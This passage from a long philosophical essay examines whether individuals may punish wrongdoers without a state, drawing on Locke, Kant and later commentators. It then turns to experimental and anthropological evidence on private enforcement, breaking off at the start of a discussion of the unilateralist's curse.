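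If consent cannot oblige Cal to leave punishment to the courts, fairness might. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit when others restrict their liberty under common rules owe them the same restraint in return. Cal sleeps more safely because his neighbours leave punishment to the courts, so he ought to do the same. Nozick rejects the general principle with an example in which neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He argues that a man who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe them a day of his time when his turn comes, because he never asked for the entertainment. The fairness argument is stronger in Cal's case, because safety from feuds matters much more than entertainment and he only has to refrain from punishing people himself. But it depends on the courts doing him some good, so it gives a man they have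 never protected little reason to leave punishment to them.

Simmons's conclusion would change little where the courts are decent. The law of nature would still forbid Cal to punish the innocent, or to punish someone the courts have already punished enough. If the courts are likely to catch Abe and judge him fairly, Cal adds little except the risk of a mistake. The conclusion matters more when the courts fail, as when a court acquits a murderer because the police mislaid the evidence. Molina had objected that a private right to punish would allow people to act in such a case. Simmons has to accept that it sometimes would, at least for someone who has not consented and knows what happened.

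States do not monopolise every kind of punishment. Parents send children to their rooms, employers sack thieves and clubs expel cheats. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak has observed that states may have sole authority only over severe punishments, perhaps those that involve violence. That limit is sensible, because a mistaken flogging is much worse than a mistaken expulsion from a club. But the severity of a punishment is only a reason for someone to control it, and doesn't explain why that should be the state rather than some other careful body.

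### When states fail

Luise Müller uses Locke's theory to defend courts that claim authority over people whose governments never accepted that authority. On 17 March 2023, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for the arrest of Russian President Vladimir Putin for the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. Müller explains that neither Russia nor Ukraine was then a member of the court, although Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. The Russian government denied that the court could try Russian officials.

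The court's judges said they had published the warrant partly to prevent further crimes, and Müller's theory is also based on deterrence. In her chapter *The Permissibility of Punishment* (2024), she starts from Locke's duty to preserve humanity and argues that punishment is permissible because it deters people from violating rights. She treats the question of who should be punished separately, so the value of deterrence does not by itself justify punishing an innocent person.

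The argument about who may punish comes in the next chapter, *The Authority to Punish* (2024), and runs roughly as follows:

1. People have basic human rights whether or not they belong to a state, and everyone shares a duty to enforce those rights for everyone else.
2. Normally we discharge this duty through a division of labour in which each just state protects its own people. A state's legitimate power depends on how well it does so.
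3. When a state fails to protect those rights, the duty falls back on everyone, and everyone has an equal right to punish those responsible.
4. Because we are equals, nobody's right takes priority, so we would have to exercise it in competition with one another.
5. This competition is incompatible with our equal status as moral authorities.
6. So we have reason to leave this condition and submit to an impartial institution that punishes on our behalf.

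Locke says something similar about citizens. When rulers betray their trust, their power returns to the people who gave it (section 149), and when judges openly twist the law to protect wrongdoers, the victims are at war with them (section 20). *The Authority to Punish* argues that the right returns to outsiders too. Simmons thinks outsiders never gave it up. Müller leaves crimes in a well-governed country to that country's own courts, which fits better than Simmons's view with how most people think of foreign thieves and murderers.

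The fourth and fifth steps need explaining. If Cal picks berries that Bea also wanted, he competes with her without treating her as an inferior. Punishment is different because Cal's choice settles a question that Bea had an equal right to judge. If he flogs Abe before she arrives, his view of the proper penalty prevails only because he runs faster. Three islanders might avoid this by taking turns or drawing lots, but then they have begun to set up an institution.

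The last step gives us a reason to submit to the court, but a reason alone doesn't give the court authority over us. Bea might have an excellent reason to let a good doctor treat her, but the doctor may not operate without her consent. Müller can answer that refusing treatment mainly affects Bea, while refusing to submit to a court leaves other people's rights unprotected. Since everyone already has a duty to protect those rights, perhaps nobody is free to refuse a fair way of doing it. The court's authority would then rest on something other than consent, which neither Locke nor Simmons allows.

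It also means that the court must be worth submitting to. Müller requires international courts to meet the highest standard of fairness and to treat those subject to them as equals, and she concludes that their authority must come from democratic procedures. The present court falls some way short of that standard. Each member state has one vote in electing judges and prosecutors, which treats states as equals but gives Nauru, with about twelve thousand people, as much say as Brazil, with more than two hundred million. The United Nations Security Council can refer crimes in non-member countries to the court, but any permanent member can veto a referral, as Russia and China did over Syria in 2014. Both can therefore protect their allies from referral without being subject to the court themselves.

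Of the things Locke says the state of nature lacks, the ICC has a written law and reasonably impartial judges, but no police. Müller notes that it depends on states for arrests and evidence, and that seventy-three per cent of the world's armed forces belong to countries outside it. In September 2024, all 124 member countries had a duty to arrest Putin if he entered their territory. Mongolia was a member, but when he visited that month, its government let him go home.

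Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law who reviewed Müller's book in 2025, has defended a different account of who may call offenders to answer. According to Long's *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents*, Duff holds that criminal law exists to hold people responsible, and that nobody has the authority to do so without a prior relationship to the offender. That relationship is shared citizenship within a country and, for international crimes, membership of the moral community of humanity.

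Duff's requirement of a shared community challenges the general right, which Müller had said needs no prior relation. The requirement explains why a French court should not try an Englishman for stealing from his English neighbour, even if he passes through Paris. Locke's argument would let the French punish him as a danger to mankind, which seems officious. But if humanity is the community that matters for the worst crimes, the requirement excludes no human being from judging them. Locke says in section 128 that the law of nature makes all mankind one community. He and Duff would then disagree mainly about theft and other ordinary crimes.

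Long thinks Duff has drawn the line between the two kinds of community too sharply. In his view, the moral community should play a larger part in domestic law, and political communities a larger part in international law. If he is right about international law, an international court that claims to speak for humanity also has to explain its relation to the countries whose people it tries.

### Before there is a court

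All these writers would prefer Cal to take Abe before a decent court if there is one. They disagree about what Cal may do if there isn't. Locke and Simmons let him act alone. Nozick would too, so long as people hold the right separately and Cal has taken enough care to find out what happened. Müller thinks Cal also has the right, but cannot use it without claiming a kind of precedence over Bea that equals do not have over one another.

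It is unclear what Müller's argument requires of Cal before an institution exists. If nobody may punish until then, Abe can go on stealing goats, and he has good reason to stop the others from setting one up. If Cal may punish for now, the conflict with equality cannot be serious enough to forbid it. Perhaps he may act alone only when waiting would leave people unprotected, and must stop when a fair court is ready to take over. That rule is reasonable, but it leaves Cal to decide whether the island can safely wait.

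Locke does not even require Cal to help set up a court. People may stay out of political society if they like, though Locke expects the inconveniences of living without a judge to drive them into it quickly. The strong are the least likely to be driven in, because someone who wins most of his fights suffers few of these inconveniences and would lose a good deal by accepting a judge. If such a person blocks every proposal for a court and then punishes his neighbours on the ground that there is no court to do it, Locke can object only when the punishment falls on the wrong people or is too harsh. A Lockean who finds this intolerable has to add a duty to accept a fair judge when one is available, and must then say whether people may be forced to comply.

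## Kant's argument against private enforcement

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that a strong islander who turns down every court has a duty to accept one, and that his neighbours may force him to. In *The Science of Right* (1797), now usually called the Doctrine of Right, he also gave a different reason for needing a court.

Locke wanted a civil state mainly because people judge badly in their own cases. Kant thought that even careful and well-meaning people would need one. He writes in section 44 that, however well disposed people are, they can never be safe from violence while each does "what seems good and right in his own eyes". Earlier, in lectures in 1784, he had said that a civil state would be unnecessary if everyone had the same insight into right and the same good will. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Arthur Ripstein (2009) bases his reading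 on the later view and leaves human failings out of the argument.

### Rights and force

Kant recognises one innate right, the right to be independent of other people's choices so far as everyone else can be equally independent. It is wrong to use force to interfere with this independence, but not to stop such interference. If Abe grabs Bea's arm, she may pull free, since he had no right to hold it. Brecher and Hirsch (2025) explain in *Sanctions and Coercion* that a wrongdoer loses his protection against force only to the extent that he is violating someone's rights. This is a kind of forfeiture, but it seems to end when Abe lets go, whereas Locke's aggressor forfeits his life until he makes peace.

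Kant concludes that having a right is the same as being authorised to uphold it by force. A creditor's right to his money, for example, means that he may make the debtor pay, not just that the debtor ought to feel obliged. Unlike Locke, however, Kant denies that people may enforce for themselves the rights they acquire by doing something, such as rights to land. Owning a field puts everyone else under a duty to keep off it, and Kant does not think the owner can create that duty by herself.

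### The strip on the ridge

Suppose Bea grazes her goats on one side of a ridge and Cal grows barley on the other. A strip of grass runs along the top. Cal believes he made the strip his when he cut down its thorn bushes and piled stones along the far edge. Bea believes that cutting bushes is not enough to acquire land, and that she made the strip hers by grazing her goats there every summer since. They agree about everything that happened, and neither wants more than their due. Cal then starts to put up a fence.

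Bea can first question whether Cal's stones bind her at all. While he stands on the strip, she may not push him off, because that would interfere with his body, just as wrenching an apple from his hand would. But if he owns the strip, she must keep off it even when he is at home. Something he did without asking her would then have taken away her freedom to walk there. Kant calls such a choice unilateral, meaning it comes from one side only, and holds that a unilateral will cannot be a law for other people.

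Cal could not solve this by asking everyone's permission, because anyone could then stop him from using anything. Kant's solution is a general law, made in everyone's name, that allows people to acquire land in a stated way. Ripstein calls the will behind such a law omnilateral, meaning it comes from all sides. If the law lets whoever clears and marks unowned land keep it, Cal still acts alone, but he exercises a power that everyone, including Bea, has given him.

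Simmons objects that people often impose duties on others without asking. Someone may occupy a public tennis court to practise his serve, or buy the rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the court already has public rules, and that the other collectors have no new duty, since they had to leave the stamp alone when the dealer owned it. This answers the examples, but a Lockean can make the same reply about the ridge. Perhaps Bea always had a duty to respect whatever others had fairly taken, and Cal's stones only mark where it applies. But then something has to settle what counts as fairly taking land.

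Now suppose Bea gives way and they agree the strip is Cal's. Kant thinks a problem of assurance remains. In section 8 he says that I need not leave other people's things alone unless they guarantee that they will do the same for me. If Cal keeps off Bea's pasture while only her own choice keeps her off his barley, he restricts himself for her benefit and depends on her goodwill in return, even if he doesn't suspect her of anything. A public authority that would restore his land or compensate him for his loss gives him security whatever she is like.

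This is the least convincing part of the argument. If Bea has respected the boundary for twenty years, it is hard to believe that Cal does her no wrong by driving a plough through her pasture, just because the island has no constable. Ripstein allows that virtue may give Cal a reason to keep off, but on his reading Bea has no right she could enforce against Cal.

The last problem is where the boundary lies. A rule that land belongs to whoever first takes control of it does not settle whether cutting thorn bushes counts as taking control. A further rule might settle that, but it too would have to be applied to particular cases. Neither Bea's rights nor Cal's can depend on the other's opinion, so neither has to give way to the other's honest judgement. Splitting the strip to avoid a quarrel might be sensible, but if Bea accepts half only because Cal is stronger, the split does not show what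 she had a right to.

Ripstein does not think every disagreement raises this problem. Someone who "disagrees" that murder is wrong has no claim that a judge needs to weigh, and others may use force to stop him. So the argument applies least to the crimes Locke mainly had in mind. But even in a murder case, someone has to decide who did it and what the penalty should be.

Kant's remedies for the problems of private enforcement are a legislature, an executive and a court, which resemble the settled law, power and impartial judge that Locke found missing from the state of nature. For Kant, each needs the others. If a court has no power behind it, its rulings take effect only against people who choose to obey. Without a legislature, enforcers act on their own initiative. The highest court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because it has authority to decide for everyone.

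### Rights while waiting for a court

If nobody fully owns anything before there is public law, it is unclear what a new court would protect. Kant answers in section 9 that people can have provisional rights, which they hold in expectation of a civil condition that will make those rights conclusive. Because Bea has been using her pasture and is willing to let a court decide who owns it, she may resist anyone who tries to take it and refuses to go to court.

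Interpreters disagree about how strong a provisional right is. Hanish (2019) describes Sharon Byrd's reading, on which people already have property rights in the state of nature and the state only secures them. This reading brings Kant close to Locke. Ripstein thinks Bea may use force to keep a thing only when taking it from her would interfere with her body. She may hold on to a goat by its rope, but if she ties it up and goes home, she has no right to use force against someone who leads it away.

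Kant's text fits neither reading perfectly. In Section 9, he lets the holder keep off people who refuse to enter a legal condition, and he does not say that she must have the thing in her hands. He also holds that Europeans may not settle on the hunting grounds or pastures of stateless peoples without their agreement. Those peoples must therefore have some claim to land they are not standing on, though no public law has confirmed it.

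### The duty to leave, and to bring others along

In section 42 Kant says that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and enter a civil condition. For him, this requirement does not depend on their consent or their interests. *The Postulate of Public Right* presents it as the culmination of Kant's whole practical philosophy.

Section 8 adds that Bea may compel anyone with whom she has a property dispute to enter a civil condition with her. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant allows the other person to move away instead. If Cal insists on staying next door and being his own judge, he wrongs Bea even if he has never touched her goats, because only his own choice protects her from him.

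Kant says that people who intend to stay in the state of nature do each other no injustice even by making war, since whatever one may do, the other may do too. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain where nobody's rights are safe. If Bea and Cal pull up each other's fences on the strip, neither can complain about the fences, but both are at fault for refusing a judge. If Bea offers to accept a judge and Cal refuses, the fault is Cal's.

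Kant says little about how Bea may compel Cal. She may not make herself the judge, because she would then be imposing her own will on him again. She has to bring him under laws that also bind her, with a judge who is neither of them. If the islanders have somebody suitable, she may presumably force Cal to appear and accept the decision. If they have nobody, she may press them to set up a court and may keep her pasture in the meantime, but she may not treat her own view of the boundary as the verdict.

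A conqueror can always abuse this permission by saying that he is bringing law to people who lack it. Kant considers this excuse in section 15, where he asks whether Europeans who come to a people with no prospect of a civil union may found colonies there by force in order to bring them into one. He says they may not, and objects that the argument would justify any means to a good end. The duty to form a civil union falls on people who cannot avoid one another, such as Bea and Cal, who share a ridge. The colonists could have avoided the people they met by not crossing the ocean.

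### Defence before there is a court

Bea needs no authority to defend her own body. The problems of unilateral choice and assurance do not arise, because she did not acquire her body by an act that put new duties on others, and she cannot leave it unguarded. Ripstein writes that in a state of nature, a person facing apparent aggression may "shoot first and ask questions later". Kant treats moderation towards an attacker as a matter of ethics, so nobody may enforce it.

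Even this right is imperfect. If Bea and Cal meet on a dark path and each honestly takes the other for an attacker, both may fight, and without a court to decide afterwards, nobody has the standing to say which of them was mistaken. Kant's reasoning does not seem to rule out help from a bystander, who would also be resisting what he takes to be a wrong. But on Ripstein's reading, Bea could not have secured his help beforehand with an enforceable contract, because contractual rights are acquired rights.

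Ripstein thinks that after the attack Bea cannot enforce even a claim to compensation. If Abe broke her arm, she would have to take something of his to make up for the loss, and without public law neither of them conclusively owns anything. Molina would have let her take a dozen chickens anyway, but on Ripstein's reading Kant would not. She may demand that Abe go with her before a judge who could award her the chickens, and force him to go if he refuses.

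Kant was at least as harsh as Locke about punishment. He says that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in prison. But he also holds that only a public court may punish, so no one could rightfully execute the murderer after the society dissolved, whereas Locke would have let anyone who later met the murderer kill him.

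### Why Kant wanted only a league of states

States are in a state of nature with one another too, and Kant thought they ought to leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* notes that he insisted on international institutions and called perpetual peace "the highest political good". His argument about neighbours suggests that any state may force the others to join it under a world government. But Kant proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members. In the Doctrine of Right he describes a permanent congress where states could settle disputes as if by a lawsuit, though the states could dissolve the congress at any time.

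Kant's best reason for treating states differently from individuals is that states already have law at home. If Bea forces Cal into a civil condition, Cal loses only a lawless freedom, but a state that forces another into a larger union may destroy courts and laws under which millions of people already have conclusive rights. Kant says that states have outgrown the right of others to compel them to join. This argument is persuasive for a well-governed state, but much less so for a tyranny whose subjects have few rights to lose.

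Kant's other reasons for accepting a league instead of a world republic are weaker. He says that states, as they understand the law of nations, do not want a world republic, so a league must serve as a substitute, but he did not excuse Cal for not wanting a court. Kant also feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how governments behave, and his case for forcing Cal into a civil condition was not supposed to depend on predictions about behaviour. If experience can count against a world state, it might also count against some smaller states.

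Kant holds that until there is a league, states may defend themselves but may not wage punitive war, because he thinks, like Pufendorf, that states have no superior. He was less consistent about preventive war. In section 56 of the Doctrine of Right he says that a weaker state in the state of nature may attack a neighbour whose power is growing dangerously, even before the neighbour has done anything. Two years earlier, in *On Perpetual Peace*, he had rejected such attacks. He argued that a state that announced this policy would only encourage its stronger neighbour to strike first, and that a policy a state cannot admit to in public is unjust. The earlier argument is better, and it fits his general view that fear of what someone may do justifies demanding a common judge.

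### Does Kant prove that there is a duty to leave?

*Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* (Slenzok and Trzcionka, 2025) argues that Kant does not establish a duty to leave the state of nature, and that his principles may even support staying in it. The argument begins with provisional rights. In Hohfeld's terms, Bea has a claim to her pasture only if others have a duty to keep off it. Kant says that nobody has to keep off other people's possessions without a guarantee that they will do the same. If Bea's provisional right puts Cal under no duty, it is not a right, and he takes nothing from her by refusing to go to court. If it does put him under a duty, she has property without a state.

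A Kantian can reply that Cal has a duty either to leave the pasture alone or to let a judge decide whose it is. Bea may enforce this duty, but it gives her less than full ownership would, because once Cal agrees to a judge she can no longer keep him out on her own authority. This reply is consistent with section 9, which allows force only against people who refuse a legal condition. Bea also gives Cal a kind of guarantee by offering to accept a judge herself.

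It does not explain why Cal has this duty. *Freedom, property rights and the state* (Vujeva, 2026) derives the duty from innate freedom. People must be able to own things to be free, and they can own things conclusively only in a civil condition, so they must enter one. On this account, the duty does not depend on anyone already owning anything, so the argument about provisional rights does not affect it.

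Slenzok and Trzcionka anticipate this kind of argument and reply that the state threatens freedom too. Particular people make its laws, impose them on everyone else, and can change them at any time, so calling their will omnilateral does not make it so. They accuse Kant of comparing anarchy as it is with the state as it ought to be, which the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. They would rather have the parties to each dispute choose their own judges. Rulings would bind only those parties, and would spread if other judges adopted them. Slenzok and Trzcionka admit that they have not shown such a system would last, and that if it broke down into chaos, a state might be better. The duty to stay in the state of nature is therefore only a presumption.

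Kantians answer that officials can act in a way Cal cannot. A judge who rules on the strip applies a law that she did not make for the occasion and that also binds her own land. Ripstein says that if she goes beyond that law, she is only another private person using force. This answer works for governments that keep to their own laws, but a despot's orders are as unilateral as Cal's fence. Kant made his position harder to defend by denying that subjects may ever rebel, even against a ruler who breaks the law.

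Private judges can also leave a dispute unsettled, because Cal may refuse every judge Bea suggests. Slenzok and Trzcionka say that once enough people in an area have accepted a convention, a newcomer who rejects it can breach "the duty to enter a lawful condition". They compare the newcomer to someone who insists on driving on the left where everyone else drives on the right, and think that others may punish him. They therefore concede to Kant that people may have to give up acting on their own judgement, and disagree with him mainly about whether only a state can make this a duty.

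It may not matter much to Bea whether the judge belongs to a state or is an umpire the whole island has long used. The difference matters more for Kant's theory, because his league of states is closer to a network of chosen judges than to a government. Slenzok and Trzcionka point out that the league is the one place where he accepts order without a state. He would need to explain why the same arrangement could not be enough for neighbours. His best reason for not forcing states under a common government is that they already have their own laws and courts. That reason would also seem to protect a village that has settled its quarrels peacefully before respected umpires for generations.

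## Whether enforcement by everyone keeps the peace

Locke's case for government depends on how people behave when they punish out of partiality and anger, whereas Kant's case against private enforcement would stand even if such enforcement worked well. On Locke's account, sensible people would have little reason to set up courts if private enforcers kept the peace about as well. Locke offers hardly any evidence that private enforcers do worse, but economists, psychologists and anthropologists have since collected some.

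### Ten players and a pot

The philosopher Jacob Barrett's *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (2019) uses a public goods game to examine Hobbes's and Locke's accounts. Ten players get $10 each, and each decides whether to put it in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by five and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put nothing in. Each $10 contribution therefore becomes $50, but the contributor gets back only $5 of it, and the other nine players get $5 each.

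Each player ends with $50 if everyone contributes and $10 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each player is $5 better off keeping his money. If nine contribute and the tenth does not, the tenth ends with $55 and the others with $45. Players who care only about money will all keep their $10 and end up $40 poorer than if they had all contributed. Hobbes thought that people without a sovereign were in roughly this position.

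If the players have something like Locke's right, any of them may pay $5 to take $10 away from someone else. A free rider punished by one person ends with $45, when he could have had $50 by contributing. If he contributes in the next round, his punisher gets $5 more from the pot than she otherwise would, which repays her, and she profits from each later round in which he contributes. The other eight players also gain $5 a round without paying anything, so each of them would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

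Suppose next that the free rider can retaliate on the same terms. He pays $5, and his punisher loses another $10. She is now down $15 and needs three rounds of renewed cooperation to break even. If the chance of a further round is always *d*, she can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) more rounds. Without retaliation, punishing him is worthwhile for her if *d* is at least a half. With retaliation, *d* must be at least three quarters, and this assumes that he retaliates only once and then cooperates. If retaliating frightens her into leaving him alone, he recovers his $5 in a single round of free riding, so retaliation can be as worthwhile for him as punishment without retaliation was for her.

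### Students who paid to punish

People also punish when they cannot expect any later benefit, which these sums leave out. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a similar game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. The students played ten rounds in which they could punish and ten in which they could not. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them points. Each point removed a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost thirty.

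Some students stayed in the same group throughout. Without punishment they contributed 7.5 tokens on average, and in the last round 53 per cent of them contributed nothing. With punishment they contributed 17 tokens on average, and in the last round 82.5 per cent contributed everything they had. Other students changed groups at random every round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting later from a free rider's better behaviour. They still punished. Their average contribution was 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. The pattern was much the same in two further sessions where nobody met the same person twice.

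Anger probably explains much of this. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine running into a group member who had put in 2 francs when everyone else had put in between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average anger was 5.7. It fell to 3.8 if the others had put in only 3 to 7 francs. Locke counted passion among the reasons for distrusting private punishers, and he may have been right, but fewer of them would punish without it.

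Cooperation was expensive to establish. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Those that kept the same members were ahead by the fourth round and finished about 20 per cent ahead. Students who kept changing groups took nine rounds to get ahead, so they must have earned less over the ten rounds than they would have without punishment.

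The results support Locke against Hobbes, since the students kept order among themselves without a sovereign. But the laboratory did much of a government's work by fixing the rules, telling everyone exactly what everyone else had contributed, and carrying out the penalties. On the island, Bea may not know who took the goat, and Abe may be stronger than she is. Keeping one's own tokens is also not theft. On Mack's narrow reading of the law of nature, it breaks no law, so the students were enforcing fair shares, which Locke did not say everyone may do.

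### Punishing the people who contributed

The students also mostly punished people who had contributed less than the average. Whom people punish depends on where the experiment takes place. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one version of the game with 1,120 university students in sixteen cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could spend one token to remove three from another member.

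Participants punished free riders fairly similarly in every city. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Boston had very little of it, and the chance to punish raised average contributions there from 9.3 tokens to 18. Muscat had the most, and contributions there were 10 tokens without punishment and 9.9 with it. In Athens, contributions were 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

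Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. In most of the cities, people who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors. Other players may have wanted to finish ahead of the rest, or disliked being shown up by generous people. A few may have meant well. For example, someone who contributed 12 tokens might punish another player for contributing 12 in the hope of moving them both towards 20.

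Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. This suggests that private enforcement works best where courts already work well, which makes it less promising as a replacement for missing courts. The evidence is only a correlation across sixteen groups of students, so it does not show that good courts cause people to punish more sensibly. People who punish sensibly may also find it easier to build good courts. Either way, the results from Boston are poor evidence of how people would behave in a state of nature.

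### When the punished can hit back

The punishers in these experiments were anonymous, so they had little reason to fear retaliation. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), the economist Nikos Nikiforakis kept Fehr and Gächter's game but added a third stage, in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return.

Among students who changed groups every round, victims retaliated after 25 per cent of the 136 punishments. More than half of those retaliations matched the original penalty exactly, and 13 per cent exceeded it. Students contributed 10.4 tokens on average in a comparison session without retaliation, and 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 in the three sessions where retaliation was possible. In the second of those three, students had contributed more when nobody could punish at all. In the last round, no one who faced possible retaliation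 contributed more than half of their tokens.

The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), reports that people who cooperate become less willing to punish free riders when the free riders can retaliate. Cooperation then breaks down, and groups earn less than they would with no punishment. So retaliation does harm mainly by discouraging people from punishing. This supports Locke's warning about offenders who resist.

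Each of these sessions had only twelve students, and the design may exaggerate or understate the problem. Players received new numbers every round, so nobody could become known as someone unwise to provoke. But each round allowed only one reply, while a real feud can go on for generations. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later ran a longer experiment of thirty rounds, with a wider range of punishment strategies. When players could not avenge a punishment, groups that could punish eventually earned more than groups that could not, but this advantage did not reliably appear when players could retaliate.

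An obvious remedy is for the contributors to punish together. In Barrett's game, nine players who share the $5 cost of a punishment pay about 56 cents each. Even if the free rider retaliates against one of them and all nine share her loss, the total is $15, or $1.67 each, and a single round of renewed cooperation more than repays that. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) modeled this idea in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. People in the model first signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Because the burden on each person shrinks as more join in, coordinated punishment can spread even when few people start it, and can leave groups better off.

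People seem to prefer punishing together (*People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, 2019). But a group that waits for a quorum before it punishes anyone has given up part of Locke's right, because each member must persuade others before acting on her own judgement. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles describe this kind of group, which is therefore something between Locke's state of nature and a court.

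### Disagreement without wickedness

A quorum also helps only if its members agree about who did wrong. Barrett concludes from the game theory and the experiments that we need government less to restrain wicked or relentlessly selfish people than "to maintain peace among those who disagree about morality."

His game shows why disagreement could be the harder problem. A selfish free rider stops once he loses more from punishment than he gains from free riding, and he retaliates only if he expects to benefit. But suppose some players believe that everyone ought to contribute, while others believe that nobody may be fined for keeping his own money. When a player of the first kind punishes one of the second kind, the victim sees an unprovoked attack and punishes it. The first player sees that as a second offence and punishes again. Each thinks he is enforcing the law of nature, and neither will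 stop just because punishing has become expensive.

A punishment and a retaliation together cost the two players $30, counting what each pays to punish and what each loses when punished. If everyone contributes, two players gain $80 between them in a round. Three such exchanges would cost them $90, more than they gain from cooperating in that round, even though neither is greedy or cruel.

Barrett's diagnosis fits the quarrel over the strip on the ridge, where Bea and Cal both wanted only their due. It also explains why adding more enforcers, or arming them better, is not enough, since that would only strengthen both sides of a moral dispute.

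The experiments support it less directly. None of those described here was designed to vary how much the players disagreed about what was right. A man in Muscat who punished a high contributor may have thought her conduct unfair, but he may also have wanted revenge or enjoyed bringing her down, and the last two motives look more like ordinary wickedness than moral disagreement. The stakes in the games are also small. A student who misjudges the others loses a few pounds, and no player can kill another or drive him off his land. People with no scruples might do much more harm in places where they could do such things.

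The experiments show that selfishness alone doesn't have to ruin private enforcement, because enough people willing to punish can keep selfish people in line. Disagreement is a good explanation of the failures, but not the only one.

### Whose business it is

The players in all these games were punishing people who had cost them money, so the games test a victim's special right to punish rather than the general right, under which Cal may punish Abe for stealing Bea's goat. *Politics in a State of Nature* (Edmundson 2013) argues that the evidence goes against the general right. Edmundson says that if everyone had Locke's right, we would expect people to behave in certain ways in experiments, and they do not. They follow norms of standing, which limit who may reproach a wrongdoer.

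In an earlier abstract of the article, Edmundson (2011) attributes this evidence to work by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram and his students. *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines*, which Milgram published with three colleagues in 1986, illustrates norms of standing. Helpers pushed into 129 queues in New York. Most objections came from the people behind them, especially the person directly behind. People further forward saw the same offence but lost no place, and they usually let it pass.

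Edmundson concludes that people are political by nature, as Aristotle thought, because even without a state they care about who is entitled to enforce a rule. Edmundson also concludes that a state's authority may consist in a moral permission, which nobody else has, to enforce moral norms by force. The state would not need the power to create new duties of obedience.

A Lockean can accept the psychological evidence and still hold that everyone has a right to enforce the law of nature. People often have rights they do not use, and Locke says they are negligent in other people's cases. Someone near the front of a queue may think he is entitled to object when a person cuts in, but decide it isn't worth a scene. People who have grown up with police may also have learned to leave enforcement to others. Bystanders do sometimes punish, however. In *Third-party Punishment and Social Norms*, Ernst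 Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) found that many onlookers would pay to punish a player who had treated somebody else unfairly.

Edmundson's argument weakens Locke's claim that the right is written in everyone's heart more than it weakens the right itself. If most people feel that a stranger's wrong is not theirs to punish, what is written there is closer to the special right. That reluctance also means that a law of nature that relies on bystanders will often go unenforced, and those who do step in may be unusually brave or unusually fond of punishing.

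### Societies without a state

Anthropologists' evidence about people who have no police ought to be more useful than experiments on students who live in a country with police. Widerquist and McCall (2015), in *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, use this evidence to test the claim that everyone is better off under a government. They concentrate on hunter-gatherer bands, nomadic groups of about 15 to 50 people. Bands have no recognised leaders or fixed membership and pay little attention to precedent, so they lack everything that Locke said was missing from the state of nature.

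Estimated homicide rates in individual stateless societies range from less than 1 to more than 1,000 a year per 100,000 people. The Batek and the Paliyan have almost no violence. The Yanomamo had a rate of about 166 around 1970, compared with 7.9 in the United States in 1970. By most estimates, stateless societies are on average much more violent than most modern states. So Hobbes was wrong that people without a sovereign must be at war. They may live in peace, as Locke held, but they usually run greater risks, as he also held.

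Widerquist and McCall object to relying on averages. If the state's authority depends on its benefiting everyone, it has to protect even the people it serves worst. Around the time of the Yanomamo estimate, the homicide rate for black men in Cleveland was 142 per 100,000. These men lived under a government with courts and police, yet they were nearly as likely to be killed as the Yanomamo.

The figures for bands should be read with some care because the populations are so small. In a band of 50, a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 means one killing every two years, and a rate of 1 means one every two thousand years. An anthropologist who spends ten years with 300 people and hears of a single killing will record a rate of 33, over four times the American rate in 1970. If the killing had happened the year after she left, she would have recorded zero. The huge differences between societies are probably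 real, but a low figure for any one of them may be partly due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the peace in peaceful bands comes from enforcement. Bands settle disputes by discussion, by force, or by splitting up, and someone who dislikes how things are done can camp a mile away. If Cal can move on whenever he falls out with Bea, the two of them may never need to punish each other. Peace kept by moving away gives little support to Locke's right. It also depends on having room to move and few possessions, so it doesn't help farmers, who cannot take their fields with them, or states, which cannot move away from their neighbours.

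### Ten careful enforcers

Even if enforcers agreed about morality, never retaliated and had no selfish motives, letting each of them act alone would still be a problem. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the action happens if just one member thinks it is a good idea. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone in it has misjudged the action.

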